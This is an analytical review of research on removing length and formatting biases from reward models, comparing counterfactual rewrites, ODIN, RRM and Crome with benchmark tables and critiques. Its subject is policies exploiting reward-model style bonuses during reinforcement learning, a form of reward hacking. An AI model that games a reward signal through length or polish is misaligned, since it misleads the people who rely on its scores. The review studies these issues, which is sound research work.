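To check the roughly 945,000 rewrites, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise whether two answers mean the same thing. They labelled the training data according to the instruction GPT-4o-mini had received, marking every content-fixed rewrite "same" and every length-fixed one "different". They then used the classifier to filter largely the same rewrites it had trained on, which removed less than 1% of them. This check is weak because, if GPT-4o-mini often made the same mistake, the classifier would have learned to accept it.

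### A flip is not a judgement

The team next looks for pairs that a reward model ranks by length. Suppose the model prefers A, the longer answer, to B. The team scores several versions of A shortened to B's length against B, and several versions of B lengthened to A's length against A. If more than half of these comparisons reverse the ranking, the team flags the pair as length-biased. It flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.43%. All 49,861 were selected because the longer answer had won, so the percentage is weak evidence about preference data in general.

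For each flagged pair, they kept the rewrites that reversed the ranking and labelled them by the new ranking, so B is chosen over the shortened A. They also added the length-fixed rewrites, with the original answer chosen over the altered one. After removing duplicates, they had 412,286 training triplets (a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one), or about 17 per flagged pair.

The flip test is a sensible way to find length bias but a poor way to decide which answer is better. Suppose answer A is a long, correct explanation that February 2100 has 28 days, and answer B is "February 2100 has 29 days." A reward model that hasn't learned the rule about century years scores A at 1.6 because it is long, and B at 1.2. When A is shortened to "February 2100 has 28 days," it scores 1.0. The test correctly shows that A scored higher because of its length, but the new label then trains the model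 to prefer B, which is wrong.

Suppose a score is the sum of the model's estimate of content and a bonus for length. Shortening A to B's length makes the bonuses equal, so the ranking flips exactly when the model rates B's content higher. The new label is therefore the reward model's own opinion, and it overrules the original label, which favoured A in every selected pair. Let p be the chance that the original label was right and q the chance that the model judges content correctly, with independent errors. The new label is then right with probability

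(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

More than half of the new labels would be correct only if q is greater than p. With p at 70% and q at 55%, 34% would be correct.

Kim and colleagues could reply that length also swayed the original labellers, which would lower p. That is plausible, but it supports dropping or down-weighting a suspect pair more than it supports reversing the label.

It is also unclear which model produced the flips. The paper calls it OpenLLaMA-3B, an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters, and mentions no reward training for it at this stage. If its scoring layer was untrained, the new labels are close to arbitrary.

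The labels of the length-fixed pairs don't depend on the flip, but these pairs have the "rewritten means rejected" problem, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the losing answer in every one. The pairs with a shortened A have the same problem. The rewrite is the winning answer only in the pairs with a lengthened B, and the paper doesn't count them.

### Reward models near chance

The baseline is an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B and trained on HH-RLHF. Kim and colleagues retrained all the weights of both the baseline and plain OpenLLaMA-3B on the new triplets. They also retrained the baseline on the triplets with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. The two-headed model in the last row is a rival method.

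The first column of results covers Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred an answer at least two bins shorter than the other. Random guessing would score 50% on these votes and on RewardBench, and 25% on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Shorter answer better (%) | RewardBench, average (%) | RewardBench, Chat (%) | RewardBench, Safety (%) | RewardBench 2, average (%) | RewardBench 2, Factuality (%) |
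|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.9 | 48.6 | 71.8 | 33.4 | 29.3 | 36.4 |
| Baseline, fully retrained | 49.3 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 52.9 | 27.6 | 46.1 |
| Plain OpenLLaMA, fully trained | 50.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 27.8 | 41.6 |
| Baseline with LoRA | 24.8 | 49.7 | 73.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 36.1 |
| Two-headed model | 46.3 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 21.9 | 30.1 |

The paper reports a RewardBench 2 average of 25.0% for the baseline, but the baseline's five listed domain scores average 29.3%, the highest of the five models.

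The rise from 24.9% to about 50% is good evidence that the models stopped favouring length, but random guessing would also score 50%. A reward model that judges content reasonably well and has no length bonus should do clearly better, as in the earlier bell-curve example, where removing the bonus left accuracy at 73%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the shorter answer wins in every test pair, so a model that had learned to penalise long answers would get an excellent score.

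The retrained models score near 50% in every RewardBench category, which Kim and colleagues describe as more balanced. Retraining removed the baseline's one real strength, Chat, and the rise on Safety could have happened without any improvement in judgement. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. A model that favours longer answers can therefore score below chance, and rise towards 50% just by losing that preference.

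The exception is factuality, where the fully retrained baseline gained almost 10 points, or about 46 more correct answers out of 475, and improved in all three runs. The length-fixed rewrites probably caused this gain, since many of them swap one fact for another. But many of the wrong answers in this domain are planted, so the gain may not extend to natural mistakes. The same model also got worse in other areas, including the maths questions in RewardBench 2, where it fell from 35.0% to chance level (24.4%).

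A 3-billion-parameter model may not know enough to judge many answers, but size is only part of the problem. In Lambert and colleagues' results, the same baseline scored 48.8%, below random guessing, while several other models with 1.4 to 3 billion parameters scored between 64% and 71%. The baseline was a bad choice for this experiment because a model that can't tell good answers from bad ones has little accuracy to preserve. It can still show that a length preference has gone, but flips based on a model like it make poor labels.

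### Why LoRA changed almost nothing

The LoRA version kept nearly all of the length bias, at 24.8% against 24.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of training few parameters with the scoring layer frozen. That may be right, but the training pairs suggest a further reason.

In every kind of training pair the paper describes, the two answers fall in the same length bin, so training on these pairs does almost nothing to directly reduce a reward model's bonus for length. The team generated many longer and shorter versions of the same answer, but used them only to find flips. They left out ties, so no reward model was trained on an answer and its padded copy labelled as equally good.

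On this account, full retraining removed the length bonus mostly by overwriting what the baseline had learned, including whatever had produced its 71.8% on Chat. Three passes through 412,286 triplets, with no ordinary preference data mixed in, could easily do that. The model trained from plain OpenLLaMA never had a length bonus, because it hadn't been trained on the data that produces one, yet its results were similar. LoRA changed the model less and left the bonus intact. A simple test would be to add tie pairs to the LoRA run. If the bias then fell, LoRA had failed to remove it because of the choice of pairs, not the small number of trainable weights.

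### Shorter answers and a higher win rate

To see how the reward models affect training, the team fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts and then ran PPO with each reward model except the LoRA one. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval against answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. Length is the average per answer, almost certainly in characters.

| Policy | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Length |
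|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 25.71 | 16.97 | 2,061 |
| PPO, baseline reward model | 28.45 | 18.97 | 2,048 |
| PPO, two-headed model | 11.34 | 12.19 | 1,026 |
| PPO, plain OpenLLaMA fully trained | 30.69 | 36.06 | 1,072 |
| PPO, baseline fully retrained | 32.55 | 37.18 | 1,118 |

(An appendix gives the last two rows the other way round, which makes little difference.)

The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.97% to 37.18%, but the plain win rate rose by only 4.1 points. The other 14.1 points come from the length correction, which estimates how each policy would do if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The correction lowers the wordy policy's win rate by 9.5 points and raises the concise policy's by 4.6. It is also imperfect, since Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

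The 4-point gain in plain win rate could be noise, because the policy before PPO won anywhere from 21.7% to 31.6% of comparisons across its three listed runs. Against the stronger Llama 3 8B, the plain win rate rose from 3.4% to about 4.4% and the length-controlled rate from 2.0% to about 6.2%. Still, holding the plain win rate steady with answers barely half as long is an achievement, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

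A reward model that scores near chance on a benchmark can still produce a better policy, because it compares different kinds of answers in benchmarks and in PPO. RewardBench pairs are mostly finished answers that differ in correctness or relevance. In PPO, the reward model scores attempts from one small policy, which may differ in cruder ways, such as repeating themselves or failing to stop.

One reason to suspect the last of these is that Kim and colleagues used the end-of-answer marker as padding when they fine-tuned the starting policy, and the standard version of the software component they list ignores padding when it computes the loss. If they didn't change that, fine-tuning didn't train the policy when to stop. A reward model with no length preference could then improve the policy a lot by training it to finish its answers, even if the reward model couldn't judge whether those answers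 were correct. This is a guess, but it would explain why answers shrank by almost half under reward models that showed no preference for short answers on the Arena pairs.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model's test scores don't determine whether training on it will improve a policy. Their four cases use the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. One policy improves cleanly and another gets worse, although all the test scores are identical. So near-chance benchmark results don't rule out an improved policy, and improvement in one policy is weak evidence that the reward model will help another.

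Singhal and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2023 without rewriting any answers. They balanced their preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange questions, this lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 8 points, according to Lamparth and colleagues, but the resulting policy wrote shorter answers and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of simulated comparisons.

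### The two-headed rival

The two-headed model comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*. It gives each answer two scores, quality and length, and fits their sum to ordinary preference labels. An extra loss term,

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

pushes anything that tracks length into the second score, which developers then discard before reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, policies trained this way won more often than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

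In Kim and colleagues' version, the policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 16.97% to 12.19%. Its answers were the shortest of all, so brevity alone doesn't earn a high score on this test, which counts in favour of the counterfactual pairs. The result is much less convincing as a comparison of methods, because this policy was trained with different software from the others and the paper gives its maximum answer length as 128 tokens in one place and 1,024 in another. Lamparth and colleagues say they can't rule out a failed re-implementation.

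Kim and colleagues also measured only win rate and length in their policies. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a direct penalty on length cut a policy's answers from 204 tokens to 170 and left its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test unchanged. But the policy began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. A length penalty is less precise than counterfactual pairs, so the policies that Kim and colleagues trained may not have changed in the same way. Testing those policies on trivia questions would show whether they did.

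## Can added pairs work without naming the style in advance?

A developer has to know that jargon or length is a problem before writing training pairs about it. Reward models also learn biases that nobody has identified, so two teams led from Google DeepMind have tried to build pairs that counter a bias toward any style. One team uses answers from other prompts, and the other has a language model edit only the qualities that make an answer good.

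### Random pairing

Singhal and colleagues had already tried borrowing answers from other prompts in their 2023 study of length and PPO. For each prompt, they relabelled the rejected answer as chosen and paired it with the chosen answer to another prompt, now labelled as rejected. For a question about February, for example, a poor answer about leap years would be labelled as better than an excellent answer about Jane Austen.

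These pairs weren't designed with length in mind, but they still discourage the reward model from favoring length. In the original data, the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. Random pairing makes the answers that tend to be short win against those that tend to be long. The table compares ordinary reward models with ones trained on the extra pairs, and the policies that PPO produced from each. The length correlation is the average correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

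| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary (%) | 61.5 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Accuracy, random pairing (%) | 62.5 | 72.6 | 80.0 |
| Length correlation, ordinary | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Policy's answer length, ordinary (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Policy's answer length, random pairing (tokens) | 139 | 256 | 112 |
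| Random-pairing policy's win rate over the ordinary one (%) | 49 | 58 | 44 |

This was the only one of the three reward-modelling changes Singhal and colleagues tested that didn't reduce accuracy. The length correlation fell on all three datasets, but the effect on policies was inconsistent. Answers became shorter only on WebGPT, and on the dialogues they became longer and worse. PPO can apparently still exploit the remaining correlation of about 0.4.

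### RRM's three rules

Liu and colleagues, the RRM team, developed this idea into a full scheme. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two answers and four borrowed ones from two other prompts. Six answers make 15 possible pairs, which they label by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
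- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

Each original pair therefore gains eight pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, plus six ties.

A dataset with two prompts illustrates the rules. For "How many days does February 2100 have?", the chosen answer is a formatted 28 and the rejected answer is a plain 29. For "Who wrote *Emma*?", the chosen answer is formatted and names Jane Austen, while the rejected answer is plain and names Charlotte Brontë. With one set of borrowed answers instead of two, the February prompt yields six pairs.

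| First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted 28 | Plain 29 | 28 wins (original label) |
| Formatted 28 | Formatted Austen | 28 wins |
| Formatted 28 | Plain Brontë | 28 wins |
| Plain 29 | Formatted Austen | 29 wins |
| Plain 29 | Plain Brontë | 29 wins |
| Formatted Austen | Plain Brontë | Tie |

The pair in which plain 29 is chosen over formatted Austen counters a preference for formatting most directly, and Singhal and colleagues used this pair. Its chosen answer is false, which Liu and colleagues accept because a rejected answer is usually still an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

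If only chosen answers have a certain style, answers with that style always win in the original data. In the full scheme, each chosen answer wins five pairs (the original one and four against borrowed answers), loses four in which it is the borrowed answer, and ties in six. Across all the pairs, the style now predicts almost nothing.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them. They kept the pairs where the model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2 from the target, which is 0.5 for ties. This kept about 35% of that half and increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Chosen answers in the larger set are shorter on average than rejected ones. The filter probably contributes to this, since an ordinary reward model is most likely to err when a long, polished answer is off topic.

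Their reward model also differs from those in the worked case, which score each answer separately. It is a pairwise preference model, which reads both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better.

### Do borrowed answers remove the style bonus?

RRM's second proposition is that training with the added pairs removes the causal arrow from artifact to label. But the labels on those pairs show only that on-topic answers beat off-topic ones and that style doesn't matter between two off-topic answers. A reward model can fit both patterns and still reward bullets whenever an answer is on topic.

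In the worked case, suppose an on-topic answer scores r + a·c + b·f, where c marks correctness and f marks formatting as before, and r is a reward for relevance. Every off-topic answer scores 0, so the borrowed ties have a margin of 0, as they should. The formatted 28 beats any borrowed answer by r + a + b, and the plain 29 beats it by r. The original pair still has a margin of a + b. None of the margins in the enlarged dataset depends on a or b separately, so the data still can't show how much of a + b comes from correctness and how much from formatting. The table takes r = 5 and compares two models that fit all the training pairs equally well.

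| Answer to the February question | Model that rewards correctness (a = 1.39, b = 0) | Model that rewards formatting (a = 0, b = 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted 28 | 6.39 | 6.39 |
| Plain 29 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Anything about *Emma* | 0 | 0 |
| Plain 28 (not in the data) | 6.39 | 5.00 |
| Formatted 29 (not in the data) | 5.00 | 6.39 |

Srivastava and colleagues use similar ties in their method, Crome, and describe the lesson of those ties in almost the same terms. They write that bullet points should earn a reward "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". They intend this as a merit, but a formatted answer of 29 is relevant to a question about February even when it is wrong.

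A real reward model need not use this loophole. If it has a single internal feature for bullets, with the same weight everywhere, the ties push that weight towards zero for on-topic answers too. The loophole means the proposition isn't guaranteed, but whether it holds in practice is an empirical question about how reward models generalise.

The most direct evidence comes from styles that Liu and colleagues added to the training data themselves. Besides the stock opening "Sure, here is the response:", they tested a mixture, putting 10% of the chosen training answers entirely in bold and then adding an emoji to the end of 10%. They trained an ordinary model and an RRM model on this data. They then sampled answers to chat prompts, added the emoji to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and ran best-of-N sampling with N at 8 and 64. RRM's selections were less skewed towards the emoji than the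 ordinary model's. All the sampled answers were on topic, so some of the indifference to style did carry over to comparisons between such answers.

An emoji that appears at random in chosen answers is an easy case, though, because it has no connection with their content. In natural data, bullets tend to accompany better content, which makes the loophole harder to rule out.

### RRM's results

Training on the enlarged dataset raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61% to 84.15%. A smaller model gained 1.2 points.

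| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 96.5 | 42.5 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RRM | 97.2 | 49.0 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

The main result, a 14-point rise on Chat Hard, is ambiguous. Many of the wrong answers in that section are off topic, and RRM adds a huge number of examples in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. The model may therefore have become better at detecting relevance, less influenced by polish, or both. Either change could raise the score without making the model better at judging factual correctness.

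The Reasoning score fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in maths and code, so there was less for the method to fix. That could explain the lack of a gain, but it is a weaker explanation for a drop. Another possible cause is the LaTeX box that marks every correct maths answer in RewardBench. A model that relies less on formatting would lose some of the points it gained from the box without getting worse at maths.

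The larger gains are in the policies. Liu and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Gemma 2 9B, used each reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded by a language model, RRM raised the score from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10. The second turn improved more than the first. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4, including best-of-64 sampling from the same starting policy.

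| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9B, ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| DPO | 9B, RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |
| DPO | 9B, RRM without ties | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |
| Best of 64 | 9B, ordinary | 40.5 | 57.6 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | 9B, RRM | 62.8 | 63.0 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 2B, ordinary | 47.3 | 52.2 | 2,316 |
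| Best of 64 | 2B, RRM | 60.4 | 56.5 | 1,870 |

Under DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by 19 percentage points, from 33.46% to 52.49%, but the plain win rate rose by only 2.2 points. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement is that the model does about as well with much shorter answers. That is useful, but it is mostly evidence about length.

The 2B model with RRM scores 72% on RewardBench, compared with 81% for the ordinary 9B model, yet its best-of-64 answers have a length-controlled win rate 20 points higher. A reward model can evidently do very well on length-controlled win rate by no longer favoring long answers, even if it is mediocre at judging answers overall. With the 9B model, RRM also raises the plain win rate for best-of-64 by 5 points, which is better evidence that it also picks better answers.

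Dropping the ties barely changed the results. The length-controlled win rate fell by 0.8 points and the MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Nearly all the benefit on these tests came from the pairs that rank an on-topic answer above an off-topic one, even though only the ties directly train the reward model to ignore style.

Borrowed answers also create a safety problem, as Liu and colleagues point out. Under an unrelated prompt, a refusal and a set of bomb-making instructions are labeled a tie, and a harmful answer that was originally rejected is labeled as chosen when paired with a borrowed answer. They propose filtering with a safety model. Still, RRM needs only the existing data and no rewriter, so it is a convenient baseline for later work. *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes finished reward models on RRM's pairs.

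### Crome edits the substance instead

Crome, from Srivastava and colleagues, specifies the qualities that make an answer good, so it doesn't need a list of styles. For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main runs) lists five such attributes. It then rewrites the rejected answer five times, improving one attribute each time, and the chosen answer five times, damaging one attribute each time, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the improved or undamaged version as preferred.

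In the paper's example, the user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. It makes the chosen answer less accurate by changing it to say that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and less complete by emptying the table's cells. In a second check, a language model discards one of the ten rewrites, which was meant to make the rejected answer more concise.

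In the example for the "format" attribute, the user asked for a table, so an answer that loses its table is worse, and a reward model should learn that. But to improve the rejected answer's format, Gemini also adds a short introductory sentence, "Here are two potential causes for global warming in a table." Liu and colleagues used a very similar stock opening as their standard example of an artifact. With Crome, developers don't have to list bad styles, but they have to rely on a language model to identify good ones.

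The accuracy edit also plants an error that is too easy to spot. The original chosen answer already had a natural mistake, claiming that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. Gemini replaced this with the claim that the land "becomes smoother", so the pair teaches the reward model to prefer a plausible error to a silly one.

Editing an answer's substance tends to change its style too, since a more complete answer is usually longer. Crome's ties are meant to address this. Each tie places two answers, either an original pair or an answer and its rewritten version, under an unrelated question. In one example, two answers about the themes of a Jacobean play become a tie under a question about serial cables. If the improved answers are longer, the ties contain the same difference in length, but with a label that treats both answers as equally good.

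Edits and ties each multiply the original 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by about ten. Srivastava and colleagues then filter the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, using the same threshold of 0.2 as RRM. The final set is about 3.5 times the original size, and they train on it with the combined loss described earlier.

Unlike borrowed answers, the edits address the identification problem, because they act like the pairs with matching formatting in the worked case. They can likewise push b below zero if their labels are more reliable than the original labels.

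### What the recovery theorem proves

The first version of the Crome paper, from June 2025, includes a proof that edits of this kind can recover the true reward. Srivastava and colleagues suppose that there are k causal attributes Cᵢ and ℓ spurious attributes Sⱼ, each equal to +1 or −1. The true reward depends on the causal attributes alone, singly and in pairs:

R* = Σ θᵢCᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ

Most of the weights θ are zero. The learned reward may also use Sⱼ, products of two spurious attributes, and products of a causal and a spurious one. Each of m edits flips one causal attribute at random and changes nothing else, and the learner sees the exact change in true reward. From all the weights that fit these changes, it picks the set with the smallest total absolute value. With high probability,

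‖θ − θ̂‖₂ ≤ c · ‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m))

where θ̂ is the learner's estimate, c is a constant and θ_rest contains all the true weights except the few largest. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. If the true reward has few enough non-zero weights, θ_rest is empty and the recovery is exact.

In the proof, an edit doesn't change the style, so Sⱼ has the same value in both answers and cancels out of their difference, as do products of two spurious attributes. Most of the remaining terms also cancel in any one edit because they don't involve the attribute that changed. The features that are left are only weakly correlated with one another, as this type of regression requires.

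The edits provide no information about a term that cancels in every edit. The learner in the theorem gives bullets a weight of zero because it is biased toward small weights, but any other weight would fit the edits equally well. A real reward model trains on the edits together with ordinary preferences, in which formatted answers often win, and nothing comparable pushes its formatting bonus to zero. So the theorem doesn't cover a flat bonus for formatting, which is the case that matters most here. It does limit the effect of mixed terms, such as a reward for accuracy that applies only when the answer has bullets.

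The theorem assumes that edits never alter style, which is false for the reason already given. It also assumes that the learner sees exact rewards, while real training has only preference labels. The constants are also very loose. Exact recovery requires fewer than k/80 non-zero weights, so k would have to exceed 80 for the guarantee to cover even one non-zero weight, and Crome names only five attributes per question. The ICLR 2026 version omits the theorem and lists formal guarantees as future work.

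### RewardBench, by section and base model

Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on three base models, using both the pairwise and the Bradley–Terry design for each. The last three columns give Crome's lead over RRM in points.

| Base model and design | Ordinary, average | RRM, average | Crome, average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
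| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

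Crome has the best average in every row. The headline gain of 5.3 points over RRM is in the first row, and 4.9 of those points come from safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome beats the ordinary model every time but scores below RRM in three of the six comparisons. The 9B figures are averages of three training runs with very similar results, while the other rows come from single runs.

Much of the safety gain probably came from filling a gap in the training data. When Srivastava and colleagues switched from UltraFeedback to 20,000 prompts from the Skywork collection, the ordinary model already scored 88.7% on Safety. Crome's lead over RRM in that section shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2, and its lead on the overall average shrank to 1.8. The reward model seems to have learned from Gemini when to refuse, which is hard to learn from UltraFeedback. That is partly a gain in substance, but it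 has little to do with separating content from style.

In the pairwise 9B run, RRM scored 74.7% on safety, below the ordinary model's 77.5%. This fits Liu and colleagues' worry about ties between safe and unsafe answers, although the safety score rose in their own run, which used a broader dataset.

A more relevant test uses the 1,105 RewardBench items in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The ordinary model got 65.3% of these right, RRM 68.6% and Crome 83.1%. RRM would probably have improved by more than 3 points if it had removed the effect of length. Crome's 18-point improvement is impressive, but some of it may be the safety gain again, because a refusal is often much shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with.

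RewardBench 2 gives a better idea of what each method taught. Its Focus domain tests whether an answer keeps to the question.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Focus | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Ties | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
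| Overall | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |

RRM gained 17 points on Focus, the skill that its pairs teach most directly, and lost 3 on Factuality. Borrowed answers seem to teach relevance but not much about truth. Crome gained 6.5 points on Factuality, or about 31 questions out of 475, which is the best sign in either paper of greater sensitivity to substance. However, over half of that domain consists of planted errors, and Crome trains on planted errors, so the gain may partly reflect that similarity.

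Crome's maths score fell by 2 points, which is only a few questions. But it had gained 8.5 points on the Reasoning section of the original RewardBench. If it had become much better at checking arguments, it should have gained something on the harder maths questions too. The Reasoning section is half code, and its maths items have the LaTeX fault, so its scores are less reliable than the newer benchmark's.

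All three pairwise models scored between 74.0% and 75.2% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, with Crome last. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen no benefit from Crome.

### Choosing among many answers

Srivastava and colleagues also used the pairwise 9B models for best-of-N sampling. Gemma 2 9B wrote N answers to each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. GPT-4 then compared the picks, with instructions to prioritize content over style.

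| N | Crome wins (%) | Ordinary model wins (%) | Ties (%) | Crome's share of decided cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 58.1 | 67 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 67 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 66 |
| 32 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 67 |

Crome's lead in wins grows with N, from 14 points to 23, but only because ties become rarer. Its share of the decided cases stays at two thirds. This is a solid advantage, but it isn't evidence for the paper's interpretation of its best-of-N results, that Crome better handles the rare, strange answers that turn up in large samples. Crome's results against RRM (45.5% to 22.0% at N = 32) are almost the same as those against the ordinary model, so RRM seems to have helped very little in this test.

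In other best-of-N tests the gains were smaller. On grade-school maths problems, all the results lie roughly between 85% and 89%, with Crome ahead. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the policy complied with 39.4% of the harmful ones at N = 32 when Crome selected the responses, against 42.1% with the ordinary model. That difference is less than 3 points, compared with a 10-point gain on RewardBench Safety. At N = 2, the policy complied with 32.2% of harmful requests with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary model. Increasing N made the policy more harmful under every reward model, though more slowly with Crome.

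After three rounds of DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 59.9% with Crome, 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the ordinary model. The plain win rates were close together, at 78.5%, 79.6% and 77.7% respectively. The policy trained with RRM wrote longer answers than the one trained with the ordinary model (3,774 characters against 3,572), whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment RRM had shortened answers by over a quarter. The two teams used different preference data and different DPO schedules, and either could explain the discrepancy, but the results show that borrowing does not reliably shorten answers.

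### Is it just Gemini's knowledge?

Gemini 2.0 Flash contains more knowledge than a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and every edit it makes transfers some of that knowledge to the reward model. Perhaps this transfer is why Crome works, and any other method of training on Gemini's judgements would have worked as well.

Data volume doesn't explain Crome's advantage over RRM. Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 50% more examples, and its RewardBench average stayed at 82.6%. Crome still scored 86.0% after they cut its data by a third. Gemini's rewrites cost about $120, compared with $300 to train the reward model, so the comparison is roughly fair on budget too.

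To test the role of the teacher, they repeated the process with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, as the rewriter. They also had both rewriters judge RewardBench directly.

| | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, no rewriter | 72.0 | 73.8 | 87.4 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B as judge | 66.5 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Crome with Gemma's edits | 68.8 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 69.1 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
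| Crome with Gemini's edits | 72.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 | 87.9 |

With edits from Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini, Crome still beats RRM overall, but its lead halves from 5.4 points to 2.7, and it loses to RRM on Chat Hard. The two rewriters agreed on about 3.6 of the five attributes per question in a sample of 50, so the difference probably lies in how well they carried out the edits. Gemma isn't a very weak model, since it scores only 2 points below Gemini as a judge on RewardBench and is three times the size of the reward model trained on its edits. The run therefore shows that Crome doesn't depend on Gemini in particular, but not that it would work with a rewriter no more capable than the reward model.

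Srivastava and colleagues put more weight on both reward models beating their teachers, by 2 to 3 points on average, and conclude that Crome does more than pass on the teacher's preferences. This is a fair point against the crudest form of the objection. But the reward models also learned from UltraFeedback's labels, which came from GPT-4, so each had a second teacher. Also, when a language model damages an answer on purpose, the damaged version can be labeled as worse without asking the model to compare the two. The model's edits can therefore transfer its knowledge more accurately than its verdicts do, so a reward model could judge answers better than its teacher using only the teacher's knowledge.

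Another control edited answers along five fixed style attributes (emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) instead of the attributes named for each question. Accuracy was clearly lower. This rules out the idea that any rewritten text would help, but pairs that treat emojis as a mark of quality are a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would spend the same $120 on having Gemini relabel ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, or write new right and wrong answers without matching their style. If a reward model trained on those pairs did as well as Crome, the counterfactual editing would explain little of Crome's gain.

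## Do the gains hold for styles absent from the added pairs?

During reinforcement learning, a policy can adopt any style that earns a higher score, including styles absent from the added pairs. Training a reward model to ignore bullets achieves little if the policy then switches to emojis.

A developer could test this directly by adding pairs for five of, say, six styles and measuring the trained model's preference for the sixth. They would then repeat the test with each style left out in turn, and compare the results with those from a model whose pairs covered all six and from a control trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

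Tests like this on reward models are very hard to find, and the closest published experiments each lack part of the design. Bharadwaj et al. had most of what such a test needs, since they trained a separate version of each reward model for each of five styles. They could have scored the jargon version on the length pairs without further training. He et al. used outside benchmarks, but those mix styles their pairs covered with styles they didn't.

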